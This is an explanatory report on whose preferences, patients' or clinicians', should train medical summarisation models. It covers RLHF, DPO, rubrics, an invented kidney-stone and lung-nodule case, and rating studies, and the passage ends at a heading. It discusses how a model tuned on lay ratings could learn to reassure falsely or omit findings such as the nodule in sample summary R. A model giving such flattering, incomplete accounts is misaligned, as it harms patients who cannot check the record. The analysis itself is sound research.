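# Whose preferences should train medical summarisation: patients or clinicians

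## How people's ratings train a medical summariser

A medical summariser is a language model that turns all or part of a patient's record into a shorter text. Hospitals use such models to brief doctors and nurses and, increasingly, to explain results to patients. The model learns language from large amounts of text, and developers then adjust it using people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. When the summaries are for patients, the obvious judges are patients, who know what they can follow and what they want to hear about, and clinicians, who know what the record means. The two groups often disagree, and the model will lean towards the preferences of whichever group's judgements were used to train it.

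### What goes in and what comes out

The input is usually a pile of notes, and summarising it mostly means leaving things out. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions with the summary a clinician wrote of that stay at discharge. Only 5.9% of the sentences appeared in the summary directly, another 30.5% were indirectly related to it, and 63.5% were not reflected in it at all.

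A clinician-facing summary is written for a health professional, such as a handover note or an account of a hospital stay. Tools already in use include Stanford's ChatEHR, Penn Medicine's Chart Hero and the chart summaries of Epic, an electronic-records company. The people who rate these summaries are clinicians like those who will use them, so they have the expertise to judge the text and can open the chart if something looks wrong.

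A patient-facing summary explains a record, a result or a visit to the patient or family. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital system in Houston, an Epic tool called Art drafts a plain-language note while the clinician looks at a lab or imaging result, and the clinician edits the draft and sends it. Staff have written over 55,000 messages this way. The hospital reports that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about results when the clinician started from Art's draft, which could mean that patients understood the results better or that the note gave them less to ask about. In Oracle's portal (2026), patients call up summaries of their visits, conditions and medications themselves.

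The question of whose preferences should count is most pressing for patient-facing summaries, because the reader and the expert are different people. The patient cannot check the summary against the record, and the clinician cannot easily read it as someone new to the vocabulary would.

Two kinds of error matter throughout this report. An omission is a fact that matters to the reader's care and is in the source but not the summary. An unsupported statement, often called a hallucination, is one that the source does not back up. Omissions seem to be more common. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements. The gap was much smaller in another review, of emergency department summaries by the older model GPT-4, where 47% of summaries had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements. Small changes in wording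 can make a statement unsupported. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a "possible drug reaction" that becomes a "drug allergy", which turns a suspicion into an established condition.

### One scan, three summaries

The running example is an invented case. A 52-year-old woman with no history of cancer comes to an emergency department with pain in her side. A CT scan of her abdomen shows a 4 mm stone in the left ureter (the tube between kidney and bladder) but no blockage. The scan also includes the bottom of her lungs, where the radiologist sees a 7 mm solid nodule (a small round spot). The radiologist's report also lists a simple cyst in the right kidney, small pouches in the bowel wall without inflammation, and mild wear in the lower spine, none of which needs action. In the report, the radiologist recommends a CT scan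 of the whole chest in six months. The emergency doctor adds in a note that the stone should pass by itself and that the nodule is probably benign.

Six months is within current guidance. *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* (Masci, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Fleischner Society's 2017 rules, which are still the latest. A patient whose abdominal scan happens to show a nodule of 6 to 8 mm should have a full chest CT after 3 to 12 months, depending on her risk of cancer. Above 8 mm the chest CT should follow at once, and below 6 mm no follow-up is needed. The American College of Radiology's *Incidentally Detected Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodule* also rates a chest CT as "usually appropriate" after such a finding. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for family doctors, puts the chance of cancer in a solid nodule under 8 mm at less than 2%. The follow-up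 scan is still done because, by the same review's figures, five-year survival is about 65% for lung cancer caught early and 10% for lung cancer caught late.

Here are three patient-facing summaries of this record.

> Summary R: Your scan explains the pain, which is good news. You have a small kidney stone, and it should pass by itself. It is not blocking your kidney.

> Summary K: 4 mm calculus in the left distal ureter without hydronephrosis, likely to pass spontaneously. 7 mm solid nodule in the right lower lobe, probably benign; recommend CT chest at six months. Simple right renal cyst, colonic diverticulosis without diverticulitis, mild degenerative change in the lumbar spine.

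> Summary S: Your pain comes from a small kidney stone, which should pass by itself. The scan also showed a 7 mm spot, called a nodule, in your right lung. It is probably harmless, but you need a CT scan of your chest in six months to check that it has not grown.

Every sentence in R is true, but R omits the nodule. This makes it a case of false reassurance, a message that leaves the reader less worried than the facts warrant. K has no omissions or unsupported statements, but the patient may well miss the one line that requires her to act. S does not mention the cyst, the pouches or the spine. These do not count as omissions here because they do not affect her care, although a patient who wants to know everything might disagree.

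### From two summaries to a preference pair

A rater is usually shown two texts for the same input and asked which is better. The two texts, with a label for the one the rater chose, form a preference pair. The rater may be a clinician or a lay rater, meaning a person without medical training. Some lay raters judge summaries of their own care, while others are proxy patients, who judge a text about someone else's case in that patient's place.

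Feedback can be a choice between two texts, but *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2023) also lists numerical scores, labels, written comments and edits. Edits suit medicine because a doctor who corrects a draft during routine work produces a better and a worse version without extra effort. Privacy rules make these corrections hard to share, so the team had ChatGPT imitate them in reverse, making good discharge summaries worse by adding some content and cutting essential facts. They then used the original as the preferred version in each pair.

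No human rater chose between those texts. The method works the same way whoever, or whatever, supplies the labels.

### The reward model

Few developers can afford to have people judge every text a model writes during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' choices. It gives each text a single number, its reward. The link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

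$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the rewards of texts $i$ and $j$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each text has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) expresses this as minimising the negative log-likelihood, $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, averaged over all pairs, where $w$ is the text the rater chose and $l$ is the other.

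Suppose that seven lay raters in ten pick R over K. The best-fitting gap is then $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points in favour of R. If seven clinicians in ten pick K over R, the gap is the same size and points the other way. (Pooling the two groups raises a problem of its own, since each text has only one reward.)

The predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every text's reward would not change them. A high reward therefore shows that these raters would tend to choose a summary over others, but not that the summary is safe. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes $r$ as the "latent true reward function representing human preferences". Here "true" means accurate about the raters' preferences, so the nodule affects the reward only if it influenced their choices.

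### The tuned model

The summariser now writes drafts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. Training on the score alone can move the model far from ordinary writing, so the objective includes a penalty. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) gives the objective to maximise as the average reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how much the tuned model's output probabilities differ from those of the starting model.

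Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Its inventors showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that for the best possible solution to that objective, the reward of a text can be written in terms of the summariser's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\bigr] + c(x)$$

The awkward term $c(x)$ depends on the record alone and not on the summary. Both texts in a pair summarise the same record, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry formula, with each difference of logarithms written as the logarithm of a fraction, gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can:

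$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

- $x$ is the input, here the scan report and the doctor's note.
- $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the summary the rater chose and the one the rater passed over.
- $D$ is the collection of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
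- $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, writes summary $y$ for input $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the reference. A higher $\beta$ means less drift.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid from before.

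For the pair in which a rater chose R over K, with $\beta = 0.1$, the two models are identical at the start, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of R and halves that of K, the expression inside $\sigma$ rises to about 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model still gets wrong change its parameters more than pairs it has already learned.

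This loss doesn't measure how accurately $y_w$ summarises $x$. If raters keep choosing texts like R, training makes the model more likely to produce whatever features those texts share. These could include short sentences and a warm opening, but also the omission of a nodule.

### Rubrics

Instead of asking which text is better, developers can ask for a rubric, a written list of criteria with points. A person or another language model then checks each summary against the list. The total can take the place of the reward in RLHF, or it can rank texts to make pairs for DPO. AI companies have had physicians write such lists. A short one for the kidney-stone scan might look like this:

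| Criterion | Points | R | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the stone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reports the nodule | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives the date of the chest scan | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Needs no medical dictionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Makes an unsupported statement | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 8 | 10 |

A rubric lets anyone see why a text scored as it did, but the choice of criteria and points still reflects people's preferences. If the dictionary line were worth 7 points instead of 2, R would beat K by 9 to 8, regardless of the nodule.

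### What a rater is judging

"Which is better?" asks a rater to do three jobs at once, and the same person is seldom equally good at all of them.

A rater checking factual accuracy compares the summary with the record and looks for unsupported statements and omissions. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians did this for 104 summaries, scoring each for accuracy and completeness. This requires access to the record and the training to read it. A lay rater who compares drafts R and S will learn from S that there is a nodule, but would have no way of knowing if both drafts left it out.

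People who rate clarity judge whether the intended reader could follow the text. Training can make a summariser's text clearer but much less accurate, as Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* when they trained a small Llama model to turn hospital-course notes into discharge instructions. Training it to imitate instructions written by clinicians raised its fluency score from 4.05 to 4.53 out of 5, but also raised the count of unsupported or contradicted statements from 29 to 57. The team then tried DPO instead, using pairs in which the preferred draft had been revised after an automatic check for unsupported content. These pairs rewarded factual support, and the count fell to 15 while fluency stayed at 4.05. Clinicians gave the fluency scores, although the instructions were for patients.

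Making summaries more faithful can also make them harder to read. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) found this effect when it tested instructions to stick closely to the record, using 4,500 patient-facing summaries of partly artificial menstrual-health records. Even patients' own ratings of clarity only capture their impressions, so finding out what they understood takes a comprehension test, with questions that have right answers.

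The remaining task is to judge what matters to the reader. Lin and colleagues defined a sentence's importance as the probability that a clinician would include it, and trained a model on clinicians' past summaries to estimate it. They then used the model to look for omissions in AI-written summaries of 25 admissions. At least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten highest-ranked possible omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a general language model judged importance. This is a sensible measure of importance when the readers are clinicians. The woman with the kidney stone may have other priorities, such as whether she can fly next week, and clinicians' past summaries are not a reliable guide to those.

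A preference pair records which summary a rater chose, but not why. If one proxy patient picks summary R over summary K because K is unreadable, and another picks R because it is comforting, both choices add the same label to the training data.

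## How patients and clinicians rate the same texts

A preference pair doesn't record the rater's reasons, so the best way to learn how patients and clinicians differ is to give both groups the same texts and compare their judgements. Researchers have seldom done this, and their panels tend to be small. A 2026 systematic review, *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, found 38 studies in which people assessed AI rewrites of scan reports. The studies involved 387 lay people and 121 clinicians in total, an average of about ten and three per study.

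Most studies of this kind collect scores on a scale of 1 to 4 or 1 to 5, whereas a reward model learns from which of two texts a rater preferred. If lay raters scored every summary half a point higher than clinicians did, both groups would still produce the same preference pairs. The choice of group matters only if the two would rank the texts differently.

### Which group gives higher scores

The study most relevant to patient-facing summaries comes from a children's hospital at Stanford. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, Han, Barnes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini explain, in six to eight plain sentences, what changed between two consecutive daily notes for each of 50 children in cardiac intensive care. Two paediatric cardiologists from a group of eight and two parents of heart patients from a group of ten rated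 each summary with the original notes beside them. The parents were proxy patients, since none of the records concerned their own children.

The parents' average scores on three helpfulness questions were between 3.25 and 3.36 out of 4, while the cardiologists averaged 2.97 on their one helpfulness question. This gap of about a third of a point is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the test didn't account for each person rating ten or more summaries, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The parents were also more comfortable with language models to begin with. Han and colleagues mention summaries that clinicians found unhelpful and parents found very helpful, which would be a real difference in preference, but they don't report how many there were.

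Lay readers sometimes rate texts lower than clinicians do. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports* (2026), three orthopaedic surgeons scored 100 reports that GPT-5 had put into plain language. Their median score was 5 out of 5 on every criterion, including how understandable the texts were. A hundred volunteers from outside healthcare then read one text each, and only 47% agreed that they understood its terms.

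### Which texts each group prefers

Early studies compared a chatbot's answers with doctors' answers. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) used 100 questions from a German health website, each with one answer from the site's doctors and one from ChatGPT. Sixty-four patients and 15 specialists scored the answers without knowing which came from ChatGPT. Patients gave ChatGPT's answers 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and the doctors' answers 2.98. The specialists also preferred ChatGPT's answers, so the two groups would have produced much the same preference pairs.

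Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, studied replies to 59 messages that patients had sent to Stanford clinicians. Thirty lay people, none of whom had written the messages, rated their satisfaction at 3.96 out of 5 for AI replies and 3.05 for the clinicians' own. The AI replies were almost six times as long, and among the clinicians' replies the longer ones satisfied people more, so part of the gap may come from busy clinicians writing short replies. Six clinicians rated the replies for information quality and empathy. They rated the AI's endocrinology replies highest, whereas the lay raters were most satisfied with its cardiology replies. Kim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction doesn't necessarily follow quality. That may be true, but this evidence for it is thin, because satisfaction averaged 4.09 in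 cardiology and 4.00 in endocrinology, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

More recent evidence comes from Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, who had three AI models answer 30 questions from an online medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. These were answers to questions, not summaries. The average ratings, out of 5, were:

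| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay raters: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay raters: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay raters: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

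Afolabi and colleagues write that the physicians clearly distinguished between the models and the lay raters hardly did. This fits the ratings for trust, where the lay averages differ by only 0.15. But for clear steps, the lay averages differ by 0.71, and the lay raters ranked the models in the same order as the physicians. For ease of understanding, they reversed that order. A developer who trained on such lay judgements would therefore get different models depending on whether the raters had practical advice or easy reading in mind.

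The same tension appears within ChatGPT's answers. Those that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were somewhat harder for lay raters to understand, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.38. With Gemini, lay raters placed more trust in the answers that physicians found more accurate (0.47). Each correlation rests on only 30 answers, and a correlation of −0.37 means that one rating accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 such correlations, and about two would pass the usual significance test by chance. Eight did, so the two groups' ratings are probably related in some way, but any single correlation could disappear if the study were repeated. The lay raters were also an unusual group, since their average age was about 25 and all of them had a degree or were studying for one.

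### Different knowledge

Some disagreements arise because one group knows something the other does not. In the German study, specialists flagged 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers as potentially harmful. They rated these answers less useful than the rest (3.93 against 4.59), while patients rated them as highly as the rest. Spotting the danger could take specialised knowledge, for example that gallstones over 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer. The specialists' lower ratings are partly to be expected, because the people who flagged an answer also rated its usefulness. The specialists also seldom agreed about which answers were potentially harmful. Three of them read each answer, and only one of the 16 was flagged by more than one reader.

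The same divide appears in summaries of MRI reports on perianal fistulas (abnormal tunnels near the anus). In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* (Anand, Ghersin and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked 250 patient-facing summaries by GPT-4o against the original reports and found unsupported statements in 11.6% of the summaries. Most were errors in the clock positions that doctors use to describe where a tunnel lies. Some summaries also left out incidental findings such as hernias and pelvic lumps, much as summary R left out the lung nodule. Separately, 61 patients each compared just one original report with its summary and found the summary clearer and just as trustworthy. Clinicians had already reviewed these texts, so the patients' trust may have been justified. But a patient would have had little reason to doubt a summary that placed a tunnel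 at three o'clock when the scan showed nine.

*Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* (Sunshine, Honce and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what patients had missed. Four patient volunteers and four neuroradiologists assessed summaries of 30 reports on scans of the brain, neck and spine. In 98% of their responses, the patients were confident that they understood the summary, compared with 26% for the original report. In 83% of their responses, the radiologists judged that the summary represented the report very or extremely well, but in 18% they said that it played down a significant finding, such as a blocked artery or a compressed nerve root.

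Sunshine and colleagues also asked both groups to state the main point of each report. The patients' answers matched the radiologists' 60% of the time after reading the report and 74% after reading the summary. After reading the summaries, patients almost always felt that they had understood, but about a quarter of their answers still missed the main point. These patients probably read medical text better than most, since they sat on the hospital's advisory council and three of the four had degrees. They were also reading about other people's scans.

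Patients also know things that clinicians don't. The orthopaedic surgeons had read thousands of MRI reports, so they could not easily tell which words a first-time reader wouldn't understand.

### Different values

Two people can know the same facts and still want different things from a text. The best evidence comes from messages between cancer patients and their doctors in China. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 consultations and had GPT-4 write its own replies to the patients. Three oncologists and 20 cancer patients rated the empathy of the doctors' and GPT-4's replies on the same five-point scale. The table shows the share of replies each group rated "great" or "excellent", the top two categories.

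| Raters and subject of the messages | Doctors' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists, explaining symptoms and results | 6% | 76% |
| Patients, explaining symptoms and results | 62% | 57% |
| Oncologists, treatment decisions | 30% | 47% |
| Patients, treatment decisions | 70% | 17% |

The oncologists rated GPT-4 as more empathetic than the doctors, while the patients rated it as less empathetic. Medical knowledge can't easily explain this, because judging whether a message is kind doesn't require medical training. Bai and colleagues suggest that the oncologists credited GPT-4 for its extra passages on mood, lifestyle and check-ups, while the patients struggled to find the answer to their question among them. This explanation is conjecture, because the panels gave scores without reasons.

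The patients also judged GPT-4's treatment advice more strictly than the oncologists did. They found only 51% of its replies at least moderately trustworthy, against 93% of the doctors' replies. The oncologists rated 97% of GPT-4's replies and 98% of the doctors' as fully accurate. The patients' ratings count against the idea that lay raters will approve of anything that sounds fluent and caring. Still, three oncologists are a small sample, and the patients were volunteers who each judged more than 400 consultations that were not their own.

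The radiologists and patients in Sunshine and colleagues' study could also suggest improvements in their own words. About half the comments from each group asked for no changes. In 38% of their comments, radiologists complained that the language was too simple, such as "lump" for "nodule" or "squishing" for "height loss". They also generally thought the summaries could be shorter. Patients more often wanted additions. They asked for more explanation of terms and of what was happening in the body in 23% of their comments, and for more specific advice about follow-up in 14%. The groups were closer on tone, since patients also asked for more professional language in 13% of their comments.

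In *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, Lizarazo Jimenez and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten patients and eight clinicians in Devon, in south-west England, about what a consultation summary should contain, before showing them any text. The summaries were for clinicians to read, but were also meant to cover the patient's life and wishes. Patients wanted them to record daily routines, support from family and friends, recent events such as a bereavement, and preferences about care. Clinicians wanted much of the same content, but most asked for brief bullet points.

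The interview method may have exaggerated both the agreement and the difference between patients and clinicians. The interviewer took everyone through the same list of topics, which encouraged similar answers on content, but asked only the clinicians how they would like to receive the information. Among the patients, older people wanted their routines recorded as a sign of independence, while younger people mostly thought routines were relevant when illness had disrupted them.

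### Different questions

Much of the apparent disagreement may come from differences in what the two groups were asked. Han and colleagues asked parents how well the summary helped them understand the changes, how helpful it would be to receive it during their own child's stay, and how much it would add to what the medical team already told them. They asked cardiologists how helpful it would be for a patient's family, which meant predicting other people's reactions. A cardiologist who liked a summary might still have given it a low score because they worried that a frightened parent would misread it.

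The two groups often rate different qualities. In Han and colleagues' study, only the cardiologists rated accuracy (3.19 out of 4) and completeness (3.04), and only the parents rated readability (3.36). Kim and colleagues asked lay people about satisfaction and clinicians about quality. In the radiology survey, the 98% measures how confident patients felt and the 83% measures how faithful radiologists thought the summaries were, so the two figures can't be meaningfully compared. Afolabi and colleagues' physicians favoured ChatGPT for accuracy, and the lay raters found Gemini easiest to read. Both groups may have been right, since the physicians weren't asked about readability and might well have agreed with the lay raters if they had been.

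Bai and colleagues and Armbruster and colleagues asked patients and clinicians identical questions, at least on empathy, and got different results. In the German study both groups found the chatbot more empathetic, and in the Chinese study only the oncologists did. The studies differ in country, illness and type of message, so it is hard to say why. The same question can also be a different task for each group. "Would this answer have helped you?" is a simple question for a patient, but a specialist has to imagine not already knowing the answer.

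### Where the groups agree

Both groups generally welcome plain-language versions of technical reports. In *Evaluation of prostate cancer pathology reports generated by ChatGPT*, surgeons were interested in using the rewritten version alongside the original for 95% of biopsy reports and 99% of reports on removed prostates. Of the patients, 76% were interested in using both versions. Patients and clinicians in the fistula study both liked bullet points, clear spacing and correct clock positions. The patients wanted a plan of next steps, and the clinicians found the summaries' "action plan" section useful.

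Both groups would therefore probably choose summary S over summary K for the woman with the kidney stone, because S is in plain language and tells her what to do next. It would hardly matter which group labelled that pair. They are more likely to disagree about R and K, because R is much easier to read but only K mentions the nodule.

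## What patients' ratings measure and what they miss

A patient who cannot check a summary against her record can judge only its length and whether it is clear, kind in tone and seemingly complete. Summary R does well by these standards because there is no visible sign that anything is missing.

If this account is right, rewording a text without changing its facts should change how much readers trust it, while making the facts worse without changing the style should make little difference.

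### Same facts, different wording

In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) tested the first prediction on 100 adults in a German radiology waiting area. Half read an invented technical report of a brain scan, which described a probable meningioma (a usually benign tumour of the brain's lining) and several incidental findings. The other half read a plain-language version by GPT-4o, which two radiologists had checked for missing or added findings. None of the readers knew that AI was involved. The technical version averaged 2.17 out of 5 for clarity and 2.83 for tone and trust, while the plain version averaged 4.00 and 4.03.

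The tone-and-trust scale also asked about respectful language and about uncertainty after reading, so trust alone may have risen less than the overall score. Readers can reasonably put more trust in a text they can follow. But no one could have told from these scores if the plain version had left out one of the incidental findings, such as the traces of an old stroke.

Readers also go by who they think wrote a text. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025), Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall gave 1,454 Americans one question each from a medical forum on Reddit, with a reply by either a physician or ChatGPT. The readers imagined that they had asked the question. The researchers told some of them the truth about the author and misled the rest. The average ratings, out of 5, were:

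| Actual author | Author readers believed in | Empathy | Quality of information | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

Readers rated the quality of the same reply higher when they believed a physician had written it, though the text itself affected ratings more than their belief about the author did. Ratings of empathy, quality and trust also rose and fell together, as they would if readers formed one overall impression and used it to answer every question.

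Research assistants who didn't know who had written each reply looked for what might create that impression. The largest difference was that the physicians seemed more rushed (2.42 on a three-point scale, against 1.11 for ChatGPT). ChatGPT's replies also had more structure, more acknowledgement of the patient's feelings and more reassurance. A model tuned on such ratings would probably learn to reassure patients even when the facts didn't warrant it.

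The readers may still have been right about quality. Ruben and colleagues didn't check the replies for correctness, but the replies came from a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in which clinicians had rated them. According to a review by Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, those clinicians judged the information good or very good in 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies and 22.1% of the physicians'. However, the physicians were volunteers answering strangers, and they might write more carefully to their own patients.

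Richter and colleagues pooled four studies and found that readers rated AI replies about one standard deviation more empathetic than doctors' replies (1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). The studies varied widely, and the review mixes patients' ratings with clinicians'. In the largest study of patients, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis rated ChatGPT only 1.38 points higher than doctors on an empathy scale from 10 to 50, and were no more satisfied with its answers. People also don't always prefer the answers they find more empathetic. In a study by He and colleagues, evaluators of answers about autism found ChatGPT more empathetic but the doctors slightly more useful, and more of them preferred the doctors' answers.

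### Length

When patients rate a longer text higher, it is hard to tell whether they prefer its length or what the extra words say. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system, who read replies to made-up messages about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Physicians had checked the AI's replies for accuracy and changed very little. The AI's replies scored higher than physicians' replies by 0.30 points out of 5 for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for people felt. They also tended to be longer and more detailed, and Cavalier and colleagues think they probably seemed more empathetic.

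In Kim and colleagues' study, satisfaction was linked to the length of the clinicians' replies but not to the length of the AI's. Perhaps readers dislike curt replies but otherwise don't care much about length. Length can still mislead a judge of summaries. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), longer summaries tended to be rated more useful but were no more factually correct. A language model did much of the judging there, so this is only weak evidence about patients.

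Cavalier and colleagues also varied what they told people about each message's author. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when the message named an AI author than when it named a human one. This could distort a comparison between a model and a doctor. It should matter less for preference pairs, because both drafts usually come from a model and any penalty would apply to both.

### Similar style, different accuracy

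The second prediction is that readers will hardly notice when accuracy falls. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a much older model, answer 150 questions from a website where doctors reply to patients. Four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate, and the team picked 30 of the more accurate answers, 30 of the less accurate ones and 30 answers by the site's doctors. Ninety-six lay people then each rated ten answers without knowing their source. All but one of the ratings below are averages out of 5.

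| Lay rating | Doctors' answers | More accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Considered the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trust | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The less accurate AI answers did about as well as the doctors' answers, but this comparison doesn't quite support Shekar and colleagues' conclusion that people trust AI too much. Six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing their source and found no significant difference in accuracy across the full set, so the doctors' answers were not a gold standard. Some of the doctors' answers were also badly written. One began "PCPNeurologist" and repeated most of the patient's question before answering it. The three kinds of answer were similar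 in length, averaging 40 to 47 words, so the AI's advantage probably came from clearer writing.

A better test is to compare the more and less accurate AI answers, which came from the same source and had much the same style. Lay raters favoured the more accurate answers on every measure in the table, but only by 0.10 to 0.26 points on the five-point scales, and some of that may be chance. An answer counted as less accurate if most of the four physicians marked it "maybe" or worse. That group therefore included doubtful answers as well as wrong ones, and lay raters might do better with blatant errors.

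In another group of about 100 people, lay raters guessed whether a doctor or AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. AI text isn't always this hard to recognise. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a comparison of advice about medicines, evaluators at three levels of expertise identified almost every chatbot answer. Those answers had a median of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians' answers. But a reader can know that a chatbot wrote a text without knowing which of its statements are wrong.

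In Armbruster and colleagues' study, specialists mostly flagged answers for recommending too much or too little treatment or testing, or for explaining too little. Patients would find these problems hard to spot without knowing what is usual.

Serious errors are also uncommon, which limits what any rater can teach a model about them. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* estimates that 7.2% of AI-rewritten scan reports contain an error and 0.9% contain a clinically significant one, although the second figure comes from only two studies. If each text in a preference pair had a 0.9% chance of such an error, fewer than 2 pairs in 100 would contain one. Even raters who noticed every serious error would provide few labels about them, and lay raters would provide fewer. The other pairs would teach the model about style and content that raters can see, but would not discourage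 it from making serious errors more often.

### Feeling informed and being informed

A patient might miss an error and still be a good judge of whether she understood the text. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, tested this with summaries of medical research papers, which pose a similar problem for the reader although they are not patient-facing summaries. They took 50 papers that each had a human-written plain-language summary, and had a language model write six more versions from each paper's abstract. A group of 150 online workers without medical training rated the texts and answered multiple-choice comprehension questions, which were the same for every version.

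The workers didn't rate any AI version significantly higher than the human-written one, and rated only one lower, on a single quality. The version the model was told to make simple received the lowest ratings for simplicity. Standard readability formulas scored the AI versions as easier to read, but people answered more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. The AI versions were longer, which may have made the answers harder to find.

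The ratings did have some relation to test scores, however. Guo and colleagues examined five ratings: simplicity, informativeness, coherence, faithfulness to the abstract and helpful background. When a reader rated a text one standard deviation higher on any of these, the test score tended to be 0.037 to 0.048 higher, or about four or five more correct answers in every hundred if scores run from 0 to 1. Faithfulness had the strongest link to scores and simplicity the weakest, but the estimates are too close to rank with confidence.

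A weak signal can be enough for training if the errors are random, because they tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings. Guo and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they would. Their averages already combined many readers, and the advantage of the human summaries still didn't show up in the ratings. More ratings of the same kind would make the averages more precise, but would not correct a bias that readers share. (Training directly on comprehension is a possible alternative, with problems of its own.)

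Plain-language rewriting can still help patients. Richter and colleagues describe a Chinese study in which patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10 when GPT-4 simplified their pathology reports. That study compared simplified reports with technical ones, but a preference pair more often contains two plain texts, and it is harder for readers to notice which of those they understand better.

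### Hopeful messages

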